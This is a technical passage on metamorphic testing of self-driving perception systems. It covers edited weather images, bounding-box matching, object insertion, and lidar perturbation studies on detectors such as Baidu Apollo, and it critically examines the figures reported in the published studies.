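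People compared the roads in 108 pairs of original and edited pictures, and at least two thirds of them agreed on 87 pairs. The validator had accepted 51 of these, and people thought three of the 51 showed a different road. It had rejected the other 36, and people thought 16 of those showed the same road. The paper reports the wrong acceptances as 3% of all the pairs, but a tester needs to know what share of the accepted pairs were wrong, which is 6%.

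Even if only 6% of the accepted pictures are unfair, most of the violations can be false alarms. Suppose a network makes a mistake on 1% of fair pictures and breaks the relation on every unfair one. Among 1,000 accepted pictures, 60 unfair ones and about nine fair ones would then produce violations, so 86% of the violations would be false alarms. This share grows as the network improves. The 6% is based on only three pictures, so the real figure could be quite different, but the example shows why people need to check a sample of the violations as well as a sample of all the pictures.

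The least realistic edits caused the most failures. In dust storms, forests and night scenes, DAVE-2 left the road 66 times with instruction editing, seven times with inpainting and four times with refinement. The paper calls instruction editing the most effective method, but it also found that these pictures differed most from the training data and that people rated them the least realistic. Some of the 66 failures may therefore be reactions to odd pictures rather than to dust or darkness.

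The study kept "winter" as a season but left out snow because a slippery road may require a different steering angle even if its shape stays the same. DeepRoad assumed that adding snow should not change the angle. That is reasonable on a gentle bend where the angle differs only slightly, but harder to defend on ice.

When a system called InterFuser was given edited pictures in a second simulator, it ran 25 red lights and hit three vehicles. It did neither with the original pictures. Here the validator also compared the regions that showed traffic lights, pedestrians, vehicles and signs, but it didn't compare their colours, so it could have missed a red light that the editing software had turned green. To save time, the tests used a faster network trained to imitate the diffusion model. This network redraws the whole picture, so it could make such a change.

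Other diffusion-based tests protect the scene in different ways. *A Digital Twin Framework for Metamorphic Testing of Autonomous Driving Systems* (2025) uses a low editing strength of 0.2 and tells the model to avoid "distorted" and "cartoonish" pictures. These settings discourage large changes but don't guarantee that the road keeps its shape. In AutoMT, Liang and colleagues use a mask to limit additions to one part of a frame, but the mask doesn't protect the later frames that the video generator makes from that frame. *Generative AI for Testing of Autonomous Driving Systems* (Song, Ye and colleagues, 2025) reviews 91 studies and lists 27 limitations of such methods, including poor output and heavy computing requirements.

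### Scoring realism

*Scalable Evaluation of the Realism of Synthetic Environmental Augmentations in Images* (Ruck, Vautravers and colleagues, 2026) used three AI models as a jury because asking people about every picture is slow. Two rule-based software libraries and four generative models added fog, rain, snow or darkness to 40 clear-weather photographs. Each juror saw the original next to the edited picture and accepted the edit only if the weather looked convincing and the rest of the scene was unchanged. The jury also judged real photographs of each condition.

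The best generative model, Alibaba's Qwen, had an overall acceptance rate of 94.8%, compared with 26.3% for the better rule-based library. The rates for each condition were:

| Condition | Real photographs | Qwen | Better rule-based library |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fog | 99.2% | 97.5% | 64.2% |
| Rain | 93.3% | 93.3% | at most 19% |
| Snow | 91.7% | 92.5% | at most 19% |
| Night | 100% | 95.8% | 15.8% |

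Qwen's snow scored slightly better than real snow, possibly because generated weather is more pronounced than a light snowfall. Ruck and colleagues prefer to use the scores to rank methods rather than as absolute measures of quality. The jurors often disagreed, with one accepting 44% of the edited pictures and another 76%. No humans checked their verdicts.

The reasons for rejection are more useful to a tester than the ranking. When the jury rejected a picture from the better rule-based library, the reason in 97.5% of cases was that it looked artificial. A changed scene was the only reason for rejecting two thirds of the rejected pictures from Qwen and 74% of those from OpenAI's model. Drawn weather is therefore usually a fair test despite looking unrealistic, but the most realistic weather sometimes changes the scene, which makes the test unfair. This affects only about 3% of verdicts for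 Qwen, but as the calculation above shows, a few per cent can be enough to account for most of a good network's violations.

### Photographs of one place in good and bad weather

Testers can avoid artificial weather by photographing the same place in different conditions. In *ACDC* (2021), Sakaridis, Dai and Van Gool drove Swiss roads in fog, rain, snow and darkness, then drove the same routes on clear days. They matched the two drives by GPS and selected 4,006 photographs taken in adverse conditions, each with a clear-day counterpart.

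The pairs are also imperfect tests. Cars and pedestrians move between the two drives, so a relation can require agreement only on things that don't move, such as roads and buildings. The viewpoints match only approximately, as *BTSeg* (2023) also notes, and snow may cover a pavement. The camera was behind the windscreen in fog, rain and snow but in front of it on clear days, so the glass is another difference between the paired images. A fog chamber gives more control. Ulm University's *Welcome to the DENSE datasets* lists 1,500 samples from one, along with 12,000 from real roads.

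ACDC's labels account for objects hidden by the weather. Annotators first labelled only what they could identify for certain in the bad-weather photograph. They then used the clear photograph and the original video to fill in or correct the rest. Any region whose label changed in this second step counts as "invalid", because a person could not identify it reliably from the bad-weather photograph alone. A tester can leave those regions out of a relation, or require a system to report low confidence there.

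The photographs show that bad weather is a serious problem for networks trained in good weather. Sakaridis and colleagues used ACDC to test a network trained on Cityscapes to label each pixel as road, car, person and so on. It scored 38.0 out of 100 for how well its regions overlapped with the correct ones.

The same photographs can show whether artificial weather is a good substitute for real weather. Agnihotri, Schader and colleagues (2025), in *Are Synthetic Corruptions A Reliable Proxy For Real-World Corruptions?*, scored a range of networks on ACDC and on clear photographs with 15 kinds of artificial damage. If the substitute is good, networks that do well on one should do well on the other, so the correlation between the two sets of scores should be near 1.

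| Artificial change | Real condition | Correlation |
|---|---|---|
| Average of all 15 | All four conditions | 0.76 |
| Snow | Snow | 0.87 |
| Frost | Fog | 0.68 |
| Fog | Fog | 0.35 |
| Brightness | Night | 0.27 |

Agnihotri and colleagues conclude that researchers don't need to collect photographs of bad weather to compare networks. That conclusion is too strong for fog, because results on artificial frost predicted results in real fog better than results on artificial fog did. A high correlation is also weak evidence of how much accuracy networks lose in real weather, since every network could lose far more in real snow than in artificial snow without changing the ranking.

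Artificial snow best predicted behaviour in real weather, although people can see that it differs from real snow, as Agnihotri and colleagues point out. Ruck and colleagues' jury found rule-based fog much more convincing than rule-based snow, yet artificial fog was a poor predictor. The two studies used different software, so the comparison is loose, but it suggests that artificial weather that looks more realistic does not necessarily predict behaviour in real weather better.

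These correlations concern accuracy, not violations of a relation. To check a relation, a tester could run a network on both photographs in each ACDC pair and count disagreements about roads and buildings, leaving out the invalid regions. The tester could then add artificial weather to the clear photographs, count again, and compare the two violation rates. This check doesn't need labels, which ACDC originally lacked for its clear photographs.

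## Relations for object detection in camera images

An object detector outputs a list of boxes, each with a label and a confidence score between 0 and 1. The list has no fixed length or order, so a tester can't subtract one output from another as with steering angles. If a detector lists five objects on a clear day and four in the rain, the second list may be missing one object, or it may be missing two and include a false one. The tester has to match the objects in the two lists before comparing them.

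Confidence scores cause a further difficulty because detectors usually report only objects that score above a threshold. With a threshold of 0.5, a detector stops reporting a pedestrian whose score slips from 0.51 to 0.49 but still reports one whose score falls from 0.99 to 0.51. A tester can reduce this problem by requiring that any object scoring above 0.5 in the first image still score at least 0.4 in the second.

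### Intersection over union

The usual measure of agreement between two boxes is intersection over union (IoU), the area that both boxes cover divided by the area that at least one of them covers:

IoU(A, B) = |A ∩ B| / |A ∪ B|

It is 1 for identical boxes and 0 for boxes that don't overlap.

Suppose a detector puts a pedestrian in the box (100, 100, 140, 200), given as the left, top, right and bottom edges in pixels from the image's top left corner. After the image is darkened slightly, the detector returns the box (108, 100, 148, 200), 8 pixels further right. Each box covers 40 × 100 = 4,000 pixels. They overlap in 32 × 100 = 3,200 pixels and together cover 4,000 + 4,000 − 3,200 = 4,800. Their intersection over union (IoU) is 3,200 / 4,800 ≈ 0.67, so the pair passes at a threshold of 0.5 and fails at 0.75.

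When a box w pixels wide moves s pixels sideways, its IoU with its original position is (w − s)/(w + s). The box can move by a third of its width before the IoU falls below 0.5, and by a seventh before it falls below 0.75. A shift of 8 pixels gives an IoU of 0.92 for a nearby car 200 pixels wide and 0.2 for a distant pedestrian 12 pixels wide.

*TigAug* (2025) tests traffic light detectors under changes to the weather, the camera and the lights themselves. It averages the detector's accuracy over ten thresholds, from 0.50 to 0.95, rather than choosing one. The pedestrian's box would count as a match at four of the ten.

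### Matching the objects in two lists

When a picture contains several objects, the tester also has to decide which boxes to compare. *Checklist to Transparently Define Test Oracles for TP, FP, and FN Objects* (Hoss, 2023) sets out the choices for comparing a detector's list of objects with a list of correct ones. The same choices arise when the second list also comes from the detector.

Most tests allow each object only one partner. Suppose two pedestrians stand close together, with boxes 40 pixels wide whose left edges are at 100 and 122. In the follow-up picture both boxes have moved 12 pixels to the left, to 88 and 110. The IoU for each possible pair is:

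| | New box at 88 | New box at 110 |
|---|---|---|
| Old box at 100 | 0.54 | 0.60 |
| Old box at 122 | 0.08 | 0.54 |

A simple program takes the best pair first, so it joins 100 to 110. That leaves 122 and 88, which hardly overlap, so the program reports one lost pedestrian and one new one. The Hungarian algorithm finds the set of pairs with the best total, so it joins 100 to 88 and 122 to 110. The violation disappears because both pairs pass the 0.5 threshold.

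The result also depends on how the test treats labels. If a van is a "car" in one output and a "truck" in the other, a test that only matches boxes with the same label reports a lost car and a new truck, while a test that matches by position reports one changed label, which is much less serious for a car that has to brake. Hoss also describes a case where the detector finds only the rear end of a truck. The box around the rear end may match nothing, even though that is the part that matters for the car behind.

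Once the objects have partners, the tester can check each pair. *SETA* (2026) joins separate checks with "and" to form a composite relation. For an object with box b, label l and confidence c, and its partner with b′, l′ and c′, such a relation could be

l = l′ and IoU(b, b′) ≥ τ and |c − c′| ≤ ε

with the added condition that no object in either list is left without a partner.

### Shifting, mirroring, scaling and cropping

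When the transformation moves things in the picture, the tester first moves the boxes in the first output to match and then compares them with the second output. A box (x₁, y₁, x₂, y₂) moves as follows:

| Change to the picture | Expected box |
|---|---|
| Shift by a to the right and b down | (x₁ + a, y₁ + b, x₂ + a, y₂ + b) |
| Mirror a picture W pixels wide | (W − x₂, y₁, W − x₁, y₂) |
| Scale by a factor k | (kx₁, ky₁, kx₂, ky₂) |
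| Crop, with the new top left corner at (p, q) | (x₁ − p, y₁ − q, x₂ − p, y₂ − q) |

In the mirrored box, x₁ and x₂ change places because the right edge becomes the left one. Labels usually stay the same, but a left-turn arrow becomes a right-turn arrow. *Metamorphic Testing for Pose Estimation Systems* (2025) concerns software that locates body parts, which should likewise label a mirrored left wrist as a right wrist. When an image is scaled down, a pedestrian 12 pixels wide may be unrecognisable at half the size, so a fair scaling relation sets a minimum size for the objects it covers.

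Shifts and crops can cut off part of an object at the edge of the picture. If the content moves 120 pixels to the left, the pedestrian's expected box becomes (−20, 100, 20, 200), half of it outside the picture. A detector that correctly boxes the visible half returns (0, 100, 20, 200). Its IoU with the untrimmed expected box is only 0.5, so the tester should trim the expected box to the picture before comparing the two.

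If only a sliver of the object remains, even a person may not recognise it, so the tester can ignore both a missing detection there and a detection that fits the sliver. The tester has to set this rule in advance, for example to cover every object that has lost more than half its box. Hoss warns that excluding areas from a test can also exclude objects that matter for safety, and a pedestrian stepping in from the side of the picture would be one.

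### MetaOD: adding one object

MetaOD, a tool by Wang and Su (2019), in *Metamorphic Testing for Object Detection Systems*, uses a different relation. If software pastes a new object into a picture without covering anything, the detector should still find everything it found before. The tool works in several steps:

1. It cuts objects out of photographs, using a network that marks the pixels belonging to each object. From 1,000 pictures in COCO, a large public collection, it obtained 5,843 objects in 79 categories. It keeps the largest 10% in each category, because small cut-outs are often blurred or incomplete.
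2. For each category in the background picture, it picks the cut-out that looks most like the objects already there and resizes it to their average size. A picture of three birds therefore gets a fourth, similar bird.
3. It pastes the cut-out close to an existing object, but never over one. It does this ten times for every object that the detector found in the original.
4. It runs the detector on the new picture, deletes the entry for the pasted object, and compares the rest with the first output.
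5. If the comparison fails, it moves the pasted object towards the middle of the group of objects and tries again, to find more varied pictures that also fail.

In a trial on 50 backgrounds, pasting a bird near an existing object caused 2,529 failures in 14,850 pictures, while pasting it at a random position caused 1,454.

For the comparison, Wang and Su treat the first output as ground truth and require a mean average precision of 100%. This standard score combines precision with recall, the share of real objects that the detector finds. Two boxes match if they have the same label and their IoU exceeds a threshold such as 0.5. A lost object lowers the score, but a new false one leaves it at 100% if its confidence is lower than that of every genuine object with the same label.

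Wang and Su tested four commercial services and four public models on 500 backgrounds:

| Detector | Test pictures | Failures | Share | Share without moved objects |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Amazon Rekognition | 38,939 | 6,060 | 15.6% | 12.3% |
| Google AutoML Vision | 18,655 | 2,738 | 14.7% | 11.6% |
| Microsoft Azure Vision | 20,453 | 2,494 | 12.2% | 9.5% |
| IBM Vision | 13,280 | 1,515 | 11.4% | 8.8% |
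| SSD MobileNet | 24,796 | 3,460 | 14.0% | 10.6% |
| SSD Inception | 29,072 | 3,988 | 13.7% | 10.6% |
| Faster R-CNN ResNet | 70,754 | 7,442 | 10.5% | 8.4% |
| Faster R-CNN Inception | 76,257 | 10,648 | 14.0% | 10.7% |
| Total | 292,206 | 38,345 | 13.1% | 10.2% |

The last column corrects for how the published totals count step 5. They include 9,386 failed pictures with a moved object but none that passed. Without those 9,386 pictures, 28,959 of 282,820 tests failed.

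Wang and Su checked about 800 of the failing pictures by hand and found only recognition failures, in which the detector lost an existing object or reported one where there was nothing. They saw no wrong labels or badly placed boxes. In one street scene, a cyclist and several cars disappeared from the output after the tool added a vehicle. (Wang and Su also retrained a detector on failing pictures, which raised its accuracy.)

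The shares are a poor way to rank the detectors. A test fails if any of the original objects changes, so a detector that finds more objects has more chances to fail, and one that finds none would get no tests. Faster R-CNN Inception found 7,349 objects in the backgrounds, and IBM's service found 1,290.

### Which output is wrong

MetaOD uses the first output as the reference, but that output may be wrong. Suppose a detector reports two cars in the original image, but one is really a rubbish bin. After the insertion, it reports only the real car. MetaOD counts this as a failure caused by the new picture, although the second output is correct. The detector did make a mistake, but on the unedited photograph.

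One such mistake can also count many times. If the detector found 15 objects in the original image, MetaOD makes 150 comparisons with that same output. A bin that scores just above the confidence threshold could drop below it in dozens of them, so the 38,345 failures reflect a smaller number of separate weaknesses.

### Whether the rest of the scene stays the same

The pasted object covers none of the other objects, so the correct detections for those objects stay the same, and the test is fair in that sense. But pasting may change the image in ways a real object would not. A pasted car, for example, has an unnatural outline, casts no shadow and reflects no light onto its surroundings.

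Wang and Su ignore the detector's result for the pasted object because poor blending affects its detection. But a visible outline around it can still affect detection of neighbouring objects, and MetaOD deliberately pastes objects close to existing ones. Wang and Su also measured how natural the pictures look by comparing the directions of edges in each new picture with those in its background. The scores were about 98% to 99%, compared with less than 50% for two unrelated pictures. But a picture that differs from its background in only one small area will score highly whatever that area contains.

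Detectors also use context, so even a well-blended edit can change how they score other objects. *Photorealistic Inpainting for Perturbation-based Explanations in Ecological Monitoring* (2025) used software to remove seals from photographs and fill the gaps with plausible ice. Removing one seal sometimes raised a detector's confidence in another. If a detector relies on context in this way, a violation after even a perfect insertion is real evidence about the detector's behaviour.

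A control test could separate the two causes. *Can We Challenge Open-Vocabulary Object Detectors with Generated Content in Street Scenes?* (2025) added plain white and grey ovals to test whether a sharp edge alone could trigger a detection. A tester using MetaOD could similarly replace the inserted object with a plain patch of the same size. If detections of neighbouring objects disappear just as often, the cause is the pasting rather than the additional object. Newer methods may reduce the problem. *MObI* (2025) inserts objects with a diffusion model, and in its published example the boxes of untouched objects hardly move.

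MetaOD's relation is conservative because it ignores the inserted object. *MultiTest* (2024), which also inserts objects into lidar scans, requires the detector to find the new object as well as all the old ones. This tests more, but the detector may miss the new object simply because the insertion looked wrong.

### Brightness changes in Baidu Apollo

Apollo is an open-source driving system from the Chinese company Baidu. In *Metamorphic Testing Harness for the Baidu Apollo Perception-Camera Module*, Zhang, Towey and colleagues (2023) tested Apollo's camera detector by brightening part of a picture. *Validating Autonomous Driving* (Zhang, 2025) gives the details. The detector, which Apollo used before version 7.0, was a YOLO network, a fast design that predicts all boxes in one pass.

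The test divides each picture with a straight line so that all the obstacles the detector found are on one side, then brightens the other side. The list of obstacles should stay the same when the brightness changes or when the bright zone grows without touching a bounding box. Zhang tried 20 layouts and ten levels of brightness on more than 2,000 pictures. The worst layouts had the bright zone above the obstacles, filling 61% to 65% of the picture. With most of these layouts, the detector broke the relation in over 40% of cases, and in one example it no longer detected a pedestrian.

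Zhang bases the relation on the assumption that pixels outside a box don't affect whether YOLO finds the object, because the network divides the picture into a grid. The violations contradict that assumption, and so does the example Zhang offers to support it, in which YOLO stops detecting an obstacle when the bright zone is some distance away and detects it again when the zone comes closer. A better justification for the relation is that a person would see the pedestrian just as well under a brighter sky.

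All ten levels of brightness caused about the same number of violations. This may mean that the hard edge between the zones matters more than the brightness, in which case the results would be weak evidence about real glare. Repeating the experiment with a gradual transition would test this.

Zhang's matching method is also crude. It first compares the number of obstacles. If the numbers are equal, it crops out the obstacles and compares their appearance with SSIM, requiring a score of at least 0.8. It doesn't compare positions, so it could match two different cars that look similar.

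### Tracking across frames

A driving system follows objects over time, so a single missed frame may do no harm. Apollo predicts where each obstacle will be next and drops it only after three consecutive misses. Zhang therefore also compared sequences of frames. In one, the detector found four obstacles in each of the first four original frames, but 3, 3, 5 and 3 in the brightened ones. These totals don't show whether the same obstacle was missing throughout, which would make Apollo lose it. To find out, the tester has to match individual objects in every frame.

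A tracker also gives each object a number. When the software runs on a brighter copy of a video, a relation can require each car to keep one number for as long as it did in the original. It can't require that number to be the same in both videos, because the numbers are arbitrary.

*Metamorphic Testing of Vision-Language Action-Enabled Robots* (2026) mentions another relation for video, under which a system should recognise the same objects when the video runs backwards. A detector that treats each frame separately satisfies this automatically. The relation does test a tracker, but a tracker can violate it without being wrong. If a pedestrian steps out from behind a van, a tracker running on the reversed video detects the pedestrian before the van hides them, so it can correctly report someone behind the van. When the video runs forwards, the tracker has no earlier frames that show the pedestrian.

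### Small changes to a recent detector

*Search-based Robustness Testing of Laptop Refurbishing Robotic Software* covers three YOLOv11 detectors that find screws for a robot that takes laptops apart. A search program added a soft-edged patch of colour near the screws, changing each colour value by at most 48 on the scale of 0 to 255. Even where every detection remained correct, the confidence or the box often changed. These are the shares of such pictures in which the change exceeded 0.05:

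| Training data | Confidence | Box position |
|---|---|---|
| Black screws only | 17.8% | 10.5% |
| Screws and other objects | 9.8% | 17.5% |
| Screws, other objects and fixtures | 1% | 0.02% |

The test pictures came from the detectors' own training data, so new pictures might give worse results.

The box figures compare each box with a human label, rather than with each other, and take the difference between the two IoU values. This can hide a movement. If a box 40 pixels wide lies 8 pixels to the left of the label in one output and 8 pixels to the right in the other, its IoU with the label is 0.67 both times. The recorded change is zero, although the IoU between the two boxes is only 0.43.

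### Vision-language models

A vision-language model takes an image and text, and can answer questions about the image or score how well the text matches it. It often returns no bounding boxes, so the tester has to compare counts, scores or sentences.

Yousaf, Arrieta and colleagues (2026), in *Search-Based Metamorphic Testing of Vision-Language Models in Autonomous Underwater Robotic Software*, tested two such models for robots that collect rubbish under water. BLIP counted the animals, plants, objects and pieces of rubbish in a picture, and CLIP gave each category a confidence score. The relation required these to stay the same under six small changes, including rotation by up to 5 degrees and zooming by a factor of 0.7 to 1.3. For BLIP, any changed count was a violation. For CLIP, the researchers tried three tolerances:

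| Changes to the picture | BLIP | CLIP, 1% | CLIP, 3% | CLIP, 5% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| One, chosen at random | 37.8% | 42.9% | 1.8% | 0% |
| All six, with random strengths | 58.8% | 91.7% | 22.7% | 1.6% |
| One, chosen by a search program | 92.8% | 73.3% | 5.5% | 0% |

CLIP looks very unstable or almost perfectly stable depending on the tolerance. Some of the violations that the search found in BLIP may be correct answers. Zooming alone accounted for 38% of them. Zooming in by a factor of 1.3 leaves only 59% of the scene if the picture keeps its size, so fish near the edge disappear and the correct count falls. With bounding boxes, a tester could exclude the objects that had left the picture. Counts don't show which objects left, or whether the model missed one fish and counted another that wasn't there.

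*VLTEST* (Duan, Lin and Yang, 2026) checks each test for this kind of unfairness. It starts from cases that the model answers correctly and alters the picture, the question or both. When the answer changes, a separate AI model first checks whether the original answer should still hold, without access to the new one, and then checks the new answer. This process confirmed 81.7% of 148,314 apparent failures. In 14.8%, the alteration had changed the correct answer. In most of the rest, the test was invalid or unclear, or the new answer was correct but worded differently. People who checked samples of the confirmed failures agreed with about nine in ten.

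Some failures appear only when the picture and the question change together. One model correctly answered that some doughnuts were brown when either the shading changed slightly or the question was reworded, but answered yellow when both changed. Duan and colleagues found 112 to 250 such failures per 1,000 combined tests in Qwen3-VL, GPT-4o mini and Gemini 2.5 Flash. These are general-purpose models that newer ones have since overtaken.

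Combining changes can also make a test unfair. In 8.3% of the apparent failures with both changes, neither change alone altered the correct answer, but the two together did. Testers therefore still have to check the combination after checking each transformation separately.

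## Relations for lidar point clouds

Each point in a lidar scan consists of its position relative to the sensor (x, y and z, in metres) and the intensity of the reflected laser light. A lidar detector returns boxes in the same coordinates, each with a centre, length, width, height and heading. A tester who moves the points can therefore use simple geometry to work out where each box should go.

The simplest relation concerns order. The points arrive as a list, but their order has no meaning, so shuffling the list should leave the boxes as they were. Another relation turns the whole scan by an angle α around a vertical line through the sensor:

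x′ = x cos α − y sin α, y′ = x sin α + y cos α, z′ = z

The centre of each box moves by the same formula, its heading changes by α, and its size stays the same. If a car is 20 metres straight ahead and the scan turns 30 degrees to the left, the new box should be 17.3 metres ahead and 10 metres to the left.

This relation needs some tolerance when applied to real detectors, even though it looks exact. Many detectors divide space into a fixed grid of small cells, and turning the scan moves points from one cell to another. Turning it can also move a car out of the area that a detector covers, such as the road ahead.

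### Distance, shadows and beams

Rotating a scan around the sensor keeps every point at the same distance from the sensor. Shifting the scan changes these distances and may produce a scan that no sensor could have recorded.

A lidar sends out its beams at fixed angles, so the gaps between them widen with distance. Suppose neighbouring measurements are 0.2 degrees apart horizontally and 0.4 degrees apart vertically, which is roughly right for a sensor with 64 beams. The back of a car (1.8 by 1.5 metres) and a pedestrian (0.5 by 1.7 metres) then get about this many points:

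| Distance | Car | Pedestrian |
|---|---|---|
| 10 m | 1,108 | 349 |
| 20 m | 277 | 87 |
| 40 m | 69 | 22 |
| 80 m | 17 | 5 |

An object returns a quarter as many lidar points each time its distance doubles. If a tester shifts the scan 20 metres forward, a car that was 20 metres away is now at 40 metres but still has 277 points instead of the 69 it would have in a real scan. A detector that has learned how many points to expect at that distance may miss the car, although this mismatch would never arise on the road.

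Beams also stop at the first solid surface, so every object has a shadow behind it that contains no points. A car 1.8 metres wide and 10 metres away hides a strip 5.4 metres wide at 30 metres. If the tester shifts the scan sideways, the shadows no longer point away from the sensor.

Finally, the beam pattern differs between sensors. A relation can require a detector to find the same objects in two sensors' scans of the same street, as long as the objects have enough points in the sparser scan. *ReaLiTy and LADS* (2026) provides data for such tests by pairing existing scans with versions converted to other sensors and to bad weather. So far, the paper has checked the sensor conversions only qualitatively.

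### Inserting a car correctly

MetaOD could paste a car into a photograph as a flat cut-out. In a scan, the new car has to have the right number of points for its distance and has to hide whatever is behind it. *MultiTest* inserts cars into scans and camera images together. For the scan, it works as follows:

1. It picks one of 1,674 three-dimensional models of cars.
2. It places the car. A neural network finds the points that belong to the road, and the program builds a surface from them and chooses a position and heading on it. Fitting a flat plane to the ground would be simpler, but the plane could take in pavements and central reservations.
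3. It rejects the position if the car would collide with something already there.
4. It works out the car's points. A virtual lidar with the same beams and field of view as the real one sends out rays and records where each first hits the model, so a more distant car automatically gets fewer points. The program then removes a few points at random, because some real pulses return too weakly to register, and adds small measurement errors.
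5. It deletes the old points that the new car hides.

After the last two steps, each beam keeps the shorter of two distances, one to the original scene and one to the added car. If the car is 12 metres away along a beam, it replaces a wall at 30 metres but not a van at 8 metres.

Simple ray casting doesn't fully reproduce real lidar data. Manivasagam (2023), in *Towards Zero Domain Gap*, notes that it misses effects such as beams that don't return, multiple echoes and spurious points, and that it represents materials inaccurately. Padusinski, Steinhauser and colleagues (2025), in *Point Cloud Recombination*, reduce this problem by inserting targets that a real lidar has recorded.

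An inserted car can hide so much of a car already in the scene that no detector should have to find it. MultiTest therefore ignores objects that are more than 90% hidden. A limit on the number of remaining points would be fairer than a percentage. Based on the figures in the table, a car that is 89% hidden has about 120 points left at 10 metres but only about eight at 40 metres. MultiTest requires the detector to find the car in both cases.

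Removing a car from a lidar scan is harder than adding one, because the scan has no points from the area behind the car, so software has to generate them. *Generating Realistic Test Scenes for V2X Communication Systems* (2025) includes relations for both inserting and deleting cars in scans shared between vehicles. Each edit has to be correct from every vehicle's viewpoint, since a car hidden from one vehicle may be fully visible to another.

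### Random points and Baidu Apollo

A much simpler edit revealed a problem in a real driving system. Zhou and Sun tested the lidar software in Baidu's Apollo. The software first uses a detailed map to discard all points outside the "region of interest", meaning the road and its junctions. A neural network then finds obstacles among the remaining points, and another component draws boxes around the obstacles. Zhou and Sun tested these three stages but not the tracker that follows.

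Their relation was an inclusion. If O is the set of obstacles that the software finds in a scan, and O′ is the set it finds after a few random points are added outside the region of interest, then

O ⊆ O′

The extra points could represent dust or sensor noise. In Zhou and Sun's example, an insect 100 metres away should not stop the software from detecting a pedestrian in front of the car. This relation is better justified than most relations for perception because it follows from the system's design. If the first stage discards the added points, the later stages never receive them.

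The scans came from demonstration data that Baidu had recorded one morning in September 2017. For each of three experiments, Zhou and Sun drew 1,000 frames at random and added 10, 100 or 1,000 points to every frame. They chose the height and reflected intensity of each point at random from the range found in that frame. These are the numbers of frames in which the software then found fewer obstacles:

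| Points added | Frames with fewer obstacles | Share | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 27 | 2.7% | 1.9% to 3.9% |
| 100 | 121 | 12.1% | 10.2% to 14.3% |
| 1,000 | 335 | 33.5% | 30.6% to 36.5% |

Adding ten points to one frame made a pedestrian disappear from the output, and adding 1,000 points to another made three cars disappear. A frame normally had more than 100,000 points, so ten more is an increase of less than 0.01%.

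The real uncertainty is larger, because frames from one recording aren't independent.

Zhou and Sun reported the problem to Baidu on 10 March 2018. On 19 March, Apollo's perception team confirmed it, saying "It might happen", and suggested fine-tuning the models on augmented data. Neither side explained how points that the map filter should have discarded could affect the result. On 18 March, an Uber test car killed a pedestrian, Elaine Herzberg, in Tempe, Arizona. The car carried the same type of lidar that collected the Apollo data, but Zhou and Sun had no access to Uber's software, so their results don't explain the crash.

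### Lost obstacles that a count can miss

For convenience, Zhou and Sun compared only the number of obstacles in the two outputs. If the number falls, at least one obstacle must be missing, so the inclusion relation has failed. But a false obstacle can offset a lost one. If the software first reports five obstacles, then misses a pedestrian but adds a false detection, the count is still five and the test passes. The inclusion relation therefore failed in at least 27, 121 and 335 frames, respectively.

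These figures are not lower bounds on the number of dangerous mistakes, because the number of reported obstacles also falls when the software puts one box around two neighbouring cars or stops reporting an obstacle that was never there.

*Hi-ALPS* (Arzberger and Tavakoli Kolagari, 2025) avoids the masking problem by matching boxes and keeping two scores. The first is the share of original objects with no match in the new output, and the second is the share of new objects with no match in the original output. In the pedestrian example, both scores are one fifth. The inclusion relation requires the first score to be zero and puts no limit on the second.

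Run-to-run variation may also explain some of the 27 frames, because some detectors give slightly different results each time they process the same scan. Zhou and Sun report no repeat runs on unchanged frames, so we don't know how often Apollo's count would have fallen without any added points. If it fell in 20 of 1,000 frames, the ten added points would account for only about seven of the 27. However, this variation can't explain the rise from 2.7% to 33.5%, because it doesn't depend on how many points the tester adds. Running each original frame a second time would have settled the question, but it would have taken 1,000 extra runs per experiment.

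Pham, Yang and Yang (2024), in *Evaluating the Robustness of LiDAR-based 3D Obstacles Detection*, ran every detector five times on the same scans. PointPillar gave identical results each time, while the number of obstacles that PointRCNN detected varied by four to seven over the whole data set.

### Changes as small as the sensor's own errors

Pham and colleagues took their limits on the input from sensor manuals. The published version, *On the Robustness Evaluation of 3D Obstacle Detection Against Specifications*, lists three popular lidars whose distance measurements can be off by up to 2, 5 and 10 centimetres. A detector has to cope with errors of that size every time it runs, so it is hard to object to a relation that requires it to find the same obstacles after a shift of 2 centimetres.

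Their tool, SORBET, made such changes to 3,769 scans from KITTI, a public collection of driving data. It also removed 60% of the points on each obstacle, roughly the effect of repainting a white car black. This is how much the number of detected obstacles changed:

| Change to the scan | PointPillar | PointRCNN | Voxel RCNN | TED | Apollo 5.5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Points anywhere shifted by up to 2 cm | 9.6% | 17.5% | 4.9% | 0% | 6.5% |
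| Points on obstacles shifted by up to 2 cm | 0% | 0.2% | 0% | 0% | 3.9% |
| One obstacle point in 10,000 removed | 0% | 0.1% | 0% | 0% | 2.5% |
| 60% of obstacle points removed | 20.8% | 23.5% | 15.0% | 9.8% | 20.1% |

The shifts in the first two rows are uniformly random. TED and Voxel RCNN detect only cars, which have more points than pedestrians and are easier to find.

These percentages include obstacles whose boxes moved but didn't vanish. Pham and colleagues count a car as detected only if its box has an IoU of at least 0.7 with the human label. Even on unchanged scans, the average IoU was between 0.7 and 0.8, so many boxes were close to the limit, and a slight shift could make a detected car count as undetected. The published version also reports larger shifts, of up to 2.3 metres.

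Apollo's results also need a control. After one or two points were removed from an obstacle, 2.5% of Apollo's detections changed and 12.5% of its boxes moved by more than 10 centimetres. Pham and colleagues explain that Apollo adds up the confidence of all the points in a region, so losing one point can push the total below a threshold. But Apollo's output, like PointRCNN's, varies between runs on identical input, so they had to report the median of five runs. They don't say how much Apollo's runs differed, and some of the 2.5% may be ordinary variation. For PointRCNN, removing points changed 17 detections, compared with four to seven between identical runs.

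*Hi-ALPS* tested six detectors on KITTI with five levels of change, altering only points on or around the objects. At the first level, it shifted points in random directions by up to 1% of the diagonal of the object's box, or about 5 centimetres for a car. This had no significant effect, which fits the second row of the table above.

At the higher levels, the detectors' mean average precision dropped to about 75% of its normal value when half of the points on an object moved towards its centre, and to less than half when the program added or removed points on the outer edges. Arzberger and Tavakoli Kolagari argue that people could still recognise the objects. These results show that the detectors depend heavily on an object's outline. However, they are weak evidence of how often the detectors would fail on the road, because no ordinary sensor error moves half the points on a car towards its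 middle.

KITTI's labels include only objects in the camera's view, while its lidar scans all the way round. Comparing a detector's two outputs with each other, rather than with the labels, therefore avoids counting a correctly detected car behind the vehicle as a false alarm.

### From thousands of failures to hundreds

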